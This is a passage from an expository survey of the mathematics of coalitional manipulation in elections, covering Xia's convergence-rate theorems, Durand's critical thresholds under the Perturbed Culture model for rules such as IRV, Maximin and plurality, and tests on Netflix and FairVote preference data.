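In the 2012 theorem, zero means that the agent has already won and needs no votes, while in the 2023 theorem it means that no profile of that size allows success. To separate these cases, Xia also studies "effective" versions of bribery and of adding or deleting votes, which count only elections where the agent's goal is not already met. Without that condition, an agent with no budget would "succeed" in making a chosen candidate win with probability about 1/m under IC.

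The 2023 theorem can also measure events that the earlier theorem treats as exceptions. For example, the probability that a lone voter can manipulate the election approaches zero as the electorate grows, so this event falls outside the earlier theorem's four cases, but the 2023 theorem gives the rate at which its probability shrinks.

### Tight rates for the familiar rules

Xia applied the theorem to integer-valued scoring rules, IRV, Maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest to the smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and elects the candidate whom no accepted majority beats. Schulze's rule compares candidates by chains of majorities, each as strong as its weakest link. For all these rules, with alphabetical tie-breaking and a fixed number of candidates, the probability under IC that a coalition of at most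 B voters can manipulate is

Θ(min{B/√n, 1})

for every B ≥ 1 and all sufficiently large n. The same rate holds for the probability that the margin of victory is at most B, and for the highest probability under any Π whose members average to the uniform distribution, provided that the members satisfy the conditions below.

For B = 1, this closes the gap between the lower bound of n⁻⁶⁷ and the upper bound of 1/√n for integer-valued scoring rules and IRV. More specialised results had already raised the lower bound for these rules to 1/n. Xia had also proved a matching lower bound for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, such as Maximin and Copeland.

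For larger coalitions, each extra member adds an amount of order 1/√n to the chance of success until the coalition's size, B, reaches order √n. This makes precise the gradual rise that Walsh saw in simulations. It also confirms Pattanaik's claim about lone voters, but shows that the protection is modest.

The rate is the same for all the rules, but the constants differ. With three candidates, the constant is 1.47 for plurality and 0.85 for Borda. The "1" in the formula stands for some positive constant rather than a probability of 1. For veto with three candidates, for example, it is one half.

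How often a voting rule produces ties is not a reliable guide to how often it can be manipulated. With three candidates under IC, Copeland produces a three-way tie in nearly 9% of large elections, but the chance that one voter can manipulate it falls like 1/√n. These ties come from majority cycles, and one voter cannot break a cycle whose majorities are comfortable. Xia gives a similar example with four candidates, where two tie under Copeland and stay tied even if a small fixed share of voters change their ballots.

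### An upper bound for every generalized scoring rule

The upper bound is more general. For any generalized scoring rule, any permitted Π and any B ≥ 1, the probability that B voters can manipulate is O(min{B/√n, 1}) if ψ = 0. The adversary's choice of distributions can therefore affect the constant but cannot raise the rate. Earlier papers had applied the near-tie argument to particular rules or to identically distributed voters, and this result extends it to the whole class.

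Xia's claim that the bound supersedes all earlier ones is slightly overstated. Baharad and Neeman allowed neighbouring voters to have correlated rankings, which independent draws cannot always reproduce. Procaccia and Rosenschein let some rankings have probability zero, which Xia's conditions exclude.

A second general theorem covers every generalized scoring rule with whole-number scores. For any budget up to a small constant times n, the highest and lowest probabilities the adversary can achieve are each zero, exponentially small or a power law like the one in the table. The exponents can depend on n. For example, under plurality with three candidates, a three-way tie is possible only if n is divisible by three, so a probability that depends on such ties can switch between zero and positive values as voters join one at a time.

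### Electing the loser

Not every kind of manipulation has a rate of B/√n. Xia also considers coalitions that want to elect the candidate with the lowest score. The members must all prefer that candidate to the sincere winner. For integer-valued scoring rules other than veto, the probability under IC is

Θ(min{B/√n, 1}^(m−1))

once n and B are large enough. In this case C₀ consists of profiles in which all m candidates tie. That takes m − 1 equations, and each one contributes a factor of B/√n. Under veto the probability is zero, since no coalition can elect the candidate who came last.

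Suppose X wins a three-candidate plurality election, Y is second and Z is last. Only voters who rank Y over Z over X can help elect Z, each by adding one vote to Z. The coalition must be roughly as large as X's lead over Z, so all three candidates must start within about B votes of one another, where B is the coalition's size. Counting such tallies among n voters gives a probability of about 0.83B²/n for small coalitions. With a million voters, a coalition of 100 can elect Z in about 0.8% of elections, and someone it prefers to the winner in about 14%. A coalition of 200 can elect Z in about 3.3%. Doubling the coalition roughly quadruples its chance of electing Z, but roughly doubles its chance of electing someone it prefers to the winner.

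With n voters and m candidates, the probability that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate the vote falls like n^(−(m−1)/2), which is faster than n⁻⁶⁷ when there are more than 135 candidates. This is consistent with the general lower bound, which counts every kind of manipulation.

### Contaminated ballots

If the second adversary may change any fixed share ψ > 0 of the ballots, the rates above no longer hold. Xia proves that, for budgets of at most order √n, the highest probability is then zero, exponentially small or bounded below by a positive constant. The constant bound applies to all the familiar rules above if the distributions in Π can average to the uniform one, even with a single manipulator and a very small ψ.

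This happens because ψn ballots eventually outnumber any random gap of order √n. Suppose ψ is 0.1% and the voters toss fair coins between two candidates. The adversary can change the gap by up to 0.002n votes, so it can create a tie if the gap is no larger than that. This works in about 16% of elections with 10,000 voters, about 95% with a million, and almost all with ten million.

The result applies to errors deliberately chosen to make the election vulnerable. Random mistakes in 0.1% of the ballots would have almost no such effect. A large enough lead also remains safe. An adversary who can alter 0.1% of the ballots cannot overcome an expected lead of 2%, and the probability of manipulation is still exponentially small.

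### Limits of the 2023 theorems

Xia assumes that every distribution in Π gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, and that Π contains its limit points. Common models such as Mallows' model, in which voters' rankings scatter around a reference ranking, meet the first condition. Single-peaked preferences violate it because, if three candidates stand on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last, so two of the six rankings have probability zero. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* makes a similar assumption for its own theorems, but its methods also work for voters spread evenly along a line with evenly spaced candidates, which suggests the restriction is partly a matter of convenience.

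IAC also falls outside the model because it amounts to first choosing the shares of the rankings at random, and some of those shares can be arbitrarily close to zero. The rate differs too, since the chance that a single voter can manipulate the result under IAC is of order 1/n.

The theorem is also limited in the last outcome, where it covers budgets a fixed proportion below or above the threshold but not those in a zone about √n votes wide around it. In the plurality example with 45%, 30% and 25%, the threshold is 0.15n, and the lead of A over B has a standard deviation of about 0.85√n. With 10,000 voters, a coalition of 1,400 succeeds about 12% of the time, one of 1,500 about half the time, and one of 1,600 about 88% of the time. With a million voters, a coalition of 140,000 succeeds with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

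The constants may also grow exponentially with m. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* gives an explicit bound. In the limit of large n, the probability that some coalition of c√n voters can change the winner is at most Kc, where K depends on the number of hyperplanes and on the probability of the rarest ranking. For plurality under IC, K is about 12 with three candidates, 175 with five and 9,000 with eight. The true constant for three candidates is about 2.9. With eight candidates and a million voters, the bound exceeds 1 even for a single voter.

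### How many voters are enough

The theorems do not specify their constants, so they cannot settle the practical question, but for a simple rule one can count the profiles directly. The table gives the probability that a single voter can manipulate plurality with three candidates under IC and alphabetical tie-breaking, alongside the estimate of 1.47/√n.

| Voters | Exact probability | 1.47/√n |
|---|---|---|
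| 10 | 28.4% | 46.4% |
| 30 | 23.9% | 26.8% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 14.7% |

The estimate is poor for a committee of ten, partly because the one or two voters who could exploit a near-tie may not have the required ranking. With 100 voters it is off by less than a percentage point, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so with 10,000 voters it should be under 0.01 percentage points. For three candidates and a balanced electorate, a few hundred voters are enough for a good estimate. Durand showed in 2025 that convergence to the limit can be exponentially fast when the electorate clearly leans towards one ranking.

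With more candidates, the limits take many more voters to reach, because the theorems treat every ranking as having many supporters. Under IC with eight candidates and a million voters, each of the 40,320 rankings has only about 25 supporters. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* gives a rounding correction of up to m!/2 ballots that holds for every n. That is up to 3 ballots for three candidates, 60 for five and 20,160 for eight, while √n is 1,000 for a million voters. The actual effect of rounding is probably much smaller for rules like plurality, which use only the first place on each ballot.

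Many recorded elections are far from the limit. Xia computed winners for the rankings in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, and found ties in 31.3% of cases under veto but only 1.6% under Borda. The veto ties arose largely in elections with more candidates than voters, where at least one candidate must receive no vetoes and often several tie with none.

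## Electorates that lean towards one ranking (2025–2026)

Under Impartial Culture (IC), the probability that a coalition can manipulate the election tends to 1 for nearly all voting rules as the electorate grows if coalitions can be any size, and is of order B/√n if they have at most B voters. Durand notes in the 2026 paper that neither result can guide a choice between rules. No candidate has a head start under IC, so a coalition has to overcome only random variation, which is small compared with the electorate under every rule.

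Durand's 2025 paper uses the Perturbed Culture, a model in which each voter holds one fixed reference ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. At θ = 0 the model is IC, and at θ = 1 all voters agree. The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 1967 to judge whether elections without a Condorcet winner matter in practice. Unlike IC, it makes such elections vanishingly rare as n grows for any θ above 0, which fits real data much better.

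A small θ means that the electorate leans mildly towards the reference ranking. With three candidates and θ = 0.1, 25% of voters hold the reference ranking and 15% hold each of the other five rankings.

### Plurality's threshold

Call the reference ranking's favourite candidate 1. In the expected profile, candidate 1 has a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places: all the reference voters, plus an equal share of the random ones. Take any rival c. The reference voters all prefer candidate 1 to c and the random voters split evenly, so a share (1 − θ)/2 would like to replace candidate 1 with c. Under plurality they can do no better than to vote for c in a block, which is enough if

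(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, or equivalently θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

Durand calls the right-hand side the critical concentration, θ_c. It is 1/7 for three candidates and 1/5 for four, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of candidates grows. In a large electorate the actual shares are almost certainly close to the expected ones, so the frequency of manipulability tends to 1 when θ is below θ_c and to 0 when θ is above it. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition.

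The expected numbers for 10,000 voters, with A over B over C as the reference ranking, are:

| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who rank A first | 4,000 | 4,667 |
| Voters who rank B first | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Extra votes B needs to catch A | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Voters who rank C over B over A | 1,500 | 1,333 |

At θ = 0.1, about 1,000 of C's supporters can elect B by voting for B. At θ = 0.2, B cannot win even if all of C's supporters who prefer B to A vote for B, because 667 fewer voters prefer B to A than rank A first. That gap is about seven standard deviations, so the chance that some coalition can succeed is below one in a trillion. With 1,000 voters, the gap is only 2.3 standard deviations, and a coalition can succeed about 2% of the time.

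Durand does not connect this threshold with the four-case theorem, but the connection can be inferred. Candidate 1 leads each rival by θn votes on average, however many candidates there are. Below the threshold, the smallest successful coalition therefore has about θn members, which is the linear case. Above it, no coalition is large enough, which is the infinite case. A limit of 1 thus involves much larger coalitions here than under IC. With a million voters and three candidates, the smallest successful coalition under plurality averages 488 voters at θ = 0 and about 100,000 at θ = 0.1.

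### Why instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero

Durand explains the resistance of instant-runoff voting (IRV) to manipulation with a new concept, the Super Condorcet Winner. A candidate c is a Super Condorcet Winner if, for every set of k candidates that includes c, more than 1/k of the voters prefer c to all the others in the set. For sets of two, this means that c is an ordinary Condorcet winner. With three candidates, the only further condition is that more than a third of the voters rank c first.

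If a Super Condorcet Winner exists, IRV elects that candidate and no coalition can prevent it. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Whichever candidates remain in a round, c has more first places than the average. The candidate with the fewest cannot be above the average, so IRV never eliminates c and c wins.
2. Suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead. All its members prefer d to c, so as long as d is in the race, none of their sincere ballots counts for c.
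3. False ballots therefore cannot take a single vote from c. In every round that includes d, c still has more than the average and survives.
4. For d to win, IRV would have to eliminate c while d was still in the race, which step 3 rules out.

In the expected profile of the Perturbed Culture, a share θ + (1 − θ)/k of the voters prefer candidate 1 to the others in any set of k candidates that includes candidate 1. That share exceeds 1/k for every θ above 0. Because the number of such sets is finite, candidate 1 is almost certainly a Super Condorcet Winner in a large electorate, and IRV's threshold is 0 for any number of candidates. The same proof covers several variants of IRV, including one that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses IRV otherwise.

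Even with a threshold of zero, a small electorate with a tiny lean can still be open to manipulation. With θ = 0.01 and 10,000 voters, candidate 1's expected vote against each rival is 5,050, only one standard deviation above half. With a million voters it is 505,000, which is ten standard deviations above half.

The two-round rule coincides with IRV for three candidates, so its threshold is also 0 there. With more candidates, a coalition has to keep candidate 1 out of the runoff, because candidate 1 would win it. To do so, it must lift both its favourite and a weak opponent above candidate 1. With five candidates, 10,000 voters and θ = 0.05, candidate 1 has 2,400 first places. The coalition needs 2,400 votes for its favourite and 1,450 to add to the weak opponent's existing votes, and it succeeds because it has 4,750 members. At θ = 0.1 it needs 4,700 votes but has only 4,500, so it fails.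 With m candidates, the threshold is (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

The proof for the two-round rule is harder than for plurality because the members must divide their votes, and a small group may be unable to do so in the right proportions. Durand illustrates this with a rule that gives 7 points for first place and 6 for second. Three voters rank A over C over B and five rank B over A over C, so A beats B by 51 points to 35. The five could elect B if 2.25 of them put A second and 2.75 put C second, but no whole-number split works. This rounding no longer matters in large electorates.

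### Thresholds for the other rules

Durand's 2026 paper finds the threshold of every standard rule based on rankings. Some of these rules are new here:

- Young's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner.
- Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Nanson's eliminates everyone below the average Borda score.
- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' pairwise preferences and elects its top candidate. Slater's does the same but counts only which candidate wins each pair, ignoring the size of the majority.
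- Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.
- Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until somebody has a majority.
- The Kim–Roush rule repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more vetoes than average.

| Rules | Threshold θ_c | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV and its variants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
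| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two-round | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Black, Slater (m ≥ 4), Copeland (m ≥ 5) | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
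| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lower threshold means a weaker lean is enough to protect the rule. How the rules rank depends on the number of candidates. The two-round rule has a lower threshold than Maximin with up to eight candidates, the same threshold with nine, and a higher one with ten or more. Plurality has the same threshold as Maximin with three candidates and the same as Black's rule with six.

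The value of 1/7 comes from what a coalition can do to a Condorcet winner c under Maximin. Suppose the coalition wants to elect d. Its members already rank d above c, so they cannot improve d's result against c, and d's score can be no higher than the number of voters who prefer d to c. They have to lower c's worst result to that number. They can lower it most by ranking c last, and then the only voters who still rank c above a third candidate e are those who prefer c to both d and e. Durand therefore calls c a pair-safe Condorcet winner if, for every choice of rivals d and e, more voters prefer c to both than prefer d to c. Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Young's rule all elect such a candidate, and no coalition can overturn the result.

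In the expected profile, a share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of voters prefers candidate 1 to two given rivals, and a share (1 − θ)/2 prefers a given rival to candidate 1. The first share is larger exactly when θ > 1/7. With three candidates, this comparison is the same for Maximin and plurality, because the voters who prefer candidate 1 to both rivals are the voters who rank candidate 1 first. With 10,000 voters and θ = 0.1, 4,000 prefer candidate 1 to both rivals and 4,500 prefer a given rival to candidate 1. At θ = 0.2, the numbers are 4,667 and 4,000. Each extra candidate takes first places from candidate 1 but leaves the Maximin comparison unchanged, because that comparison involves only three candidates.

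Two stricter conditions explain the thresholds of the next two families. Under Baldwin's rule, a coalition can add up the damage it does in several contests. A Condorcet winner is set-safe if its margin over each rival d is larger than the total of the defeats that d's supporters could inflict on it against any set of other candidates. The number of such defeats grows with m, and so does the threshold. Dodgson's rule has the same threshold, although a set-safe winner does not always protect it from manipulation. A Condorcet winner is resistant if, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters prefer it to both. Nobody can make a resistant winner appear to lose a contest, so when one exists, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is immune. The threshold for this condition is 1/4, the worst value a rule of that kind can have, and Black's rule has it.

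Every resistant winner is set-safe, and every set-safe winner is pair-safe, but being a Super Condorcet Winner is a separate condition. Suppose five voters rank B over A over C, four rank A over C over B, and two rank C over A over B. Four of the eleven voters rank A first, and A beats both rivals, so A is a Super Condorcet Winner and IRV is safe. But A is not pair-safe, because only four voters prefer A to both rivals while five prefer B to A.

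The opposite happens with a candidate who is almost everybody's second choice. In another of Durand's examples, nine voters choose among A and four rivals. Each rival is the favourite of two voters, who put A second, and the ninth voter puts A first. For any two rivals, five voters prefer A to both, so A is a resistant winner. But IRV eliminates A in the first round, because only one voter puts A first.

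Some rules have no threshold. If a rule uses plurality when n is even and the two-round system when n is odd, then for θ between those two systems' thresholds, the combined rule's frequency of manipulability alternates between nearly 1 and nearly 0 as n increases. This example is artificial, but Copeland with four candidates can behave similarly under some tie-breaking rules.

### How fast the limit arrives

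Away from the threshold, convergence is exponential. The 2025 paper proves this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its expected value. If no coalition can manipulate any profile in which each ranking's share is within ε of its expected value, then the frequency of manipulability is at most

2·m!·exp(−2ε²n).

The factor m! appears because the proof bounds the error for each ranking separately. For plurality above its threshold θ_c, Durand sets ε = (θ − θ_c)(3m − 2)/(2·m!), which is proportional to the distance from the threshold.

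At θ = 0.3, ε is about 0.092 with three candidates, and the bound for 1,000 voters is 12·exp(−16.8), or about 6 in 10 million. With four candidates, ε falls to about 0.021 and the bound becomes 48·exp(−0.00087n), which exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until n reaches about 4,500. With five candidates, the bound is uninformative until n reaches about 195,000.

The proof's value of ε is also too large, because if every relevant share were off by ε in the same direction, the errors together would more than cancel candidate 1's advantage. The resulting bound is still correct for three or more candidates, because Hoeffding's inequality can be applied directly to candidate 1's first places minus the number of voters who prefer a given rival. If the expected gap is a share g of the electorate, this gives (m − 1)·exp(−g²n/2). With four candidates and θ = 0.3, g is 0.125, and the bound for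 1,000 voters is 0.12%. The original bound therefore needs so many voters to take effect because of the method of proof, and an electorate of 1,000 voters is already very close to the limit.

Durand also used simulations to measure how fast the frequency falls as n grows, with a million random profiles for each point. Under plurality with four candidates, it falls like exp(−Cn) for large n. Far from the threshold, C grows like (θ − θ_c)², as the bound suggests. Close to the threshold, the measured exponent was 1.265 instead of 2. Physicists call this a critical exponent. Durand found different values for other rules and numbers of candidates but did not explain them.

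The smaller exponent for plurality is probably an artefact of the electorates simulated. Cramér's theorem, a standard result on rare events, gives the exact decay rate as C = −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²), where p is candidate 1's expected share of first places and q is the expected share of voters who prefer a given rival. With four candidates, this is close to (θ − 0.2)² down to the threshold. At θ = 0.205, the electorate must grow by about 41,000 voters for the frequency to fall by a factor of 2.7. The simulated electorates had at most 1,000 voters, too few to show that decay.

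### At the threshold

If θ equals θ_c exactly, the expected profile does not determine how often manipulation is possible. In Durand's simulations of plurality, the frequency of manipulability seemed to approach a limit below 1 that rises with the number of candidates. The 2025 paper states this as a conjecture, and the 2026 paper still lists behaviour at the threshold as future work.

For plurality, the Central Limit Theorem is enough to confirm the conjecture. At the threshold, the number of voters who prefer a given rival to candidate 1 equals, on average, the number who rank candidate 1 first. For large n, the differences between these two numbers for each rival are jointly normal, with mean zero and a correlation of 5/6 between any two of them. Candidate 1 is safe only if, for every rival, more voters rank candidate 1 first than prefer that rival to candidate 1. The limiting frequency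 of manipulable elections is therefore 59.3% for three candidates and 64.0% for four. It rises with each further rival but stays below 1.

IRV's threshold is θ = 0, which is IC. The limit there is about 16.9% for three candidates, and Durand conjectures that it lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any number of candidates. The Super Condorcet Winner can be used to show that the limit is below 1. Under IC, a given candidate meets each of the 2^(m−1) − 1 conditions with a probability that tends to one half, and no two conditions are negatively correlated, so the probability that all of them hold stays above a positive constant. For four candidates, this crude argument guarantees that IRV is safe in at least 3% of large elections, and the true figure is surely much higher. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) is about this limit.

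### Tests on film ratings and city elections

Durand tested the theory on two collections of preferences. The Netflix data treat films as candidates and users as voters, with preferences taken from the users' star ratings. They contain 2,243 profiles with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,000 to 91,880 voters. The FairVote data come from 162 American political elections with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Many users gave two films the same rating, and many voters ranked only some of the candidates, so Durand broke ties and completed the rankings at random. Repeating this for each profile produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

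| Share of profiles | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| In which no coalition can manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |

A Super Condorcet Winner thus exists in about 98% of the profiles in which IRV is safe in the Netflix data, and in more than 99% of those in the FairVote data. Such winners are common because a candidate only has to do better than average in every comparison, and a slight general preference for that candidate is usually enough.

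The FairVote figures are less precise than they look, because all 10,044 profiles derive from 162 elections. The 3.7% of profiles in which a coalition can manipulate IRV correspond to about six elections. Filling in incomplete ballots at random also adds the uniformly random preferences that the model assumes for voters who do not hold the reference ranking.

The 2026 comparison covers all the rules in the table of thresholds. For each profile, a program tries to find a successful coalition or prove that none exists, and it leaves at most about 5% of cases undecided for any rule. With five or more candidates, manipulation frequencies within the Maximin family differ by less than half a percentage point in both the Netflix and FairVote data. The same is true of the Baldwin family, apart from Dodgson's undecided cases. Frequencies within the Black family agree to within 1 point in the Netflix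 data and 1 to 4 points in the FairVote data.

With five candidates, the order of the thresholds closely matches that of the observed frequencies, and the changes with m mostly match too. In the Netflix data, the two-round rule falls behind Maximin at seven or eight candidates, while the theory predicts nine. IRV stays below 12% for every number of candidates.

FairVote elections are much less open to manipulation than Netflix profiles, but the order of the rules is nearly the same in both. The model can explain this. If each election has its own degree of lean, a rule is manipulable in the elections whose lean falls below its threshold. The mix of leans affects how often each rule is manipulable, but a rule with a lower threshold is manipulable in fewer elections whatever the mix. The model can therefore rank the rules without an estimate of θ.

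The families might still agree for some other reason, such as similar counting methods, but the Viennot rule is some evidence against that. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest first places meet head to head and the loser drops out, which is very different from Maximin. A pair-safe winner does not protect the Viennot rule either. Yet its threshold is 1/7, and its observed frequencies are very similar to those of the Maximin family.

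The predictions fail mainly for Bucklin and for the rules that count last places. Coombs is more manipulable than expected from its threshold. Bucklin is more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less manipulable with four or more. Veto and Kim–Roush have almost identical frequencies of manipulability, although their thresholds at five candidates are 1 and 0.6 respectively. These frequencies are close to the highest of any rule with five or more candidates. With fewer candidates, both rules are less manipulable than predicted.

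Durand attributes these failures to the lower part of the reference ranking. Voters who hold that ranking veto candidate m, so candidate 1 gets as many vetoes on average as candidates 2 to m − 1, whereas a real favourite would presumably get fewer. With three candidates, A and B therefore receive equal numbers of vetoes on average at any θ. At θ = 0.3 with 10,000 voters, each gets about 2,333 vetoes and the gap between them averages about 55. Many voters prefer the runner-up to the winner but sincerely veto C, and about 55 of them can change the result by vetoing the winner instead. Veto is an exception to the division between linear and infinite cases, because its smallest coalition stays of order √n at every θ below 1. The lean also makes veto more manipulable than it is under IC, where half of all elections cannot be manipulated by a coalition of any size.

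Bucklin's results are similarly distorted, because the reference voters all rank candidate 2 second. Durand suggests that Mallows' model, in which small departures from the reference ranking are the most common, may suit these rules better. A preliminary analysis in the 2025 paper indicates that the frequency with which IRV can be manipulated also falls to zero under Mallows' model when the electorate leans even slightly towards one ranking.

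### What one favoured ranking leaves out

Both models have a single centre, but some electorates have two. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and found that IRV and its variants were generally the most resistant to manipulation, but this advantage seemed to disappear when preferences were single-peaked.

For example, suppose that of 100 voters on a left–right line, 40 rank Left over Centre over Right, 35 rank Right over Centre over Left, 15 rank Centre over Left over Right, and 10 rank Centre over Right over Left. IRV eliminates Centre and elects Left over Right by 55 to 45. But if six of Right's supporters put Centre first, Centre has 31 first places and Right has 29, so IRV eliminates Right and Centre beats Left by 60 to 40. Centre beats both rivals head to head but has only a quarter of the sincere first places, so it is not a Super Condorcet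 Winner. If voters draw their rankings from these shares, the frequency of manipulability for IRV tends to 1 as the electorate grows. IRV's threshold of zero therefore applies to a lean towards one ranking, not to every departure from a balanced electorate.

The exponential convergence also depends on voters drawing their rankings independently with a fixed θ. A scandal or other event that moves many voters at once makes θ uncertain. If θ were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the frequency for plurality with three candidates would tend to about 43% as the electorate grew, rather than to 0 or 1.

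Finally, the theory assumes that everyone who would gain can coordinate. Durand acknowledges a possible objection, that coalition members cannot hold one another to an agreement. The objection is stronger in an electorate with a lean than under IC, because a plurality coalition may then need a tenth of all voters. The frequencies make more sense under the 2026 paper's other interpretation, as a measure of regret, which is how often a group of sincere voters could see from the result that they would have done better with different ballots.

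The ranking of rules also depends on the measure. Berker and colleagues count how many honest ballots a lie is worth in the worst case, and on this measure Maximin and IRV both do far worse than Borda. With 10,000 voters and five candidates, a lie is worth about 7,500 honest ballots under Maximin and 3 under Borda.
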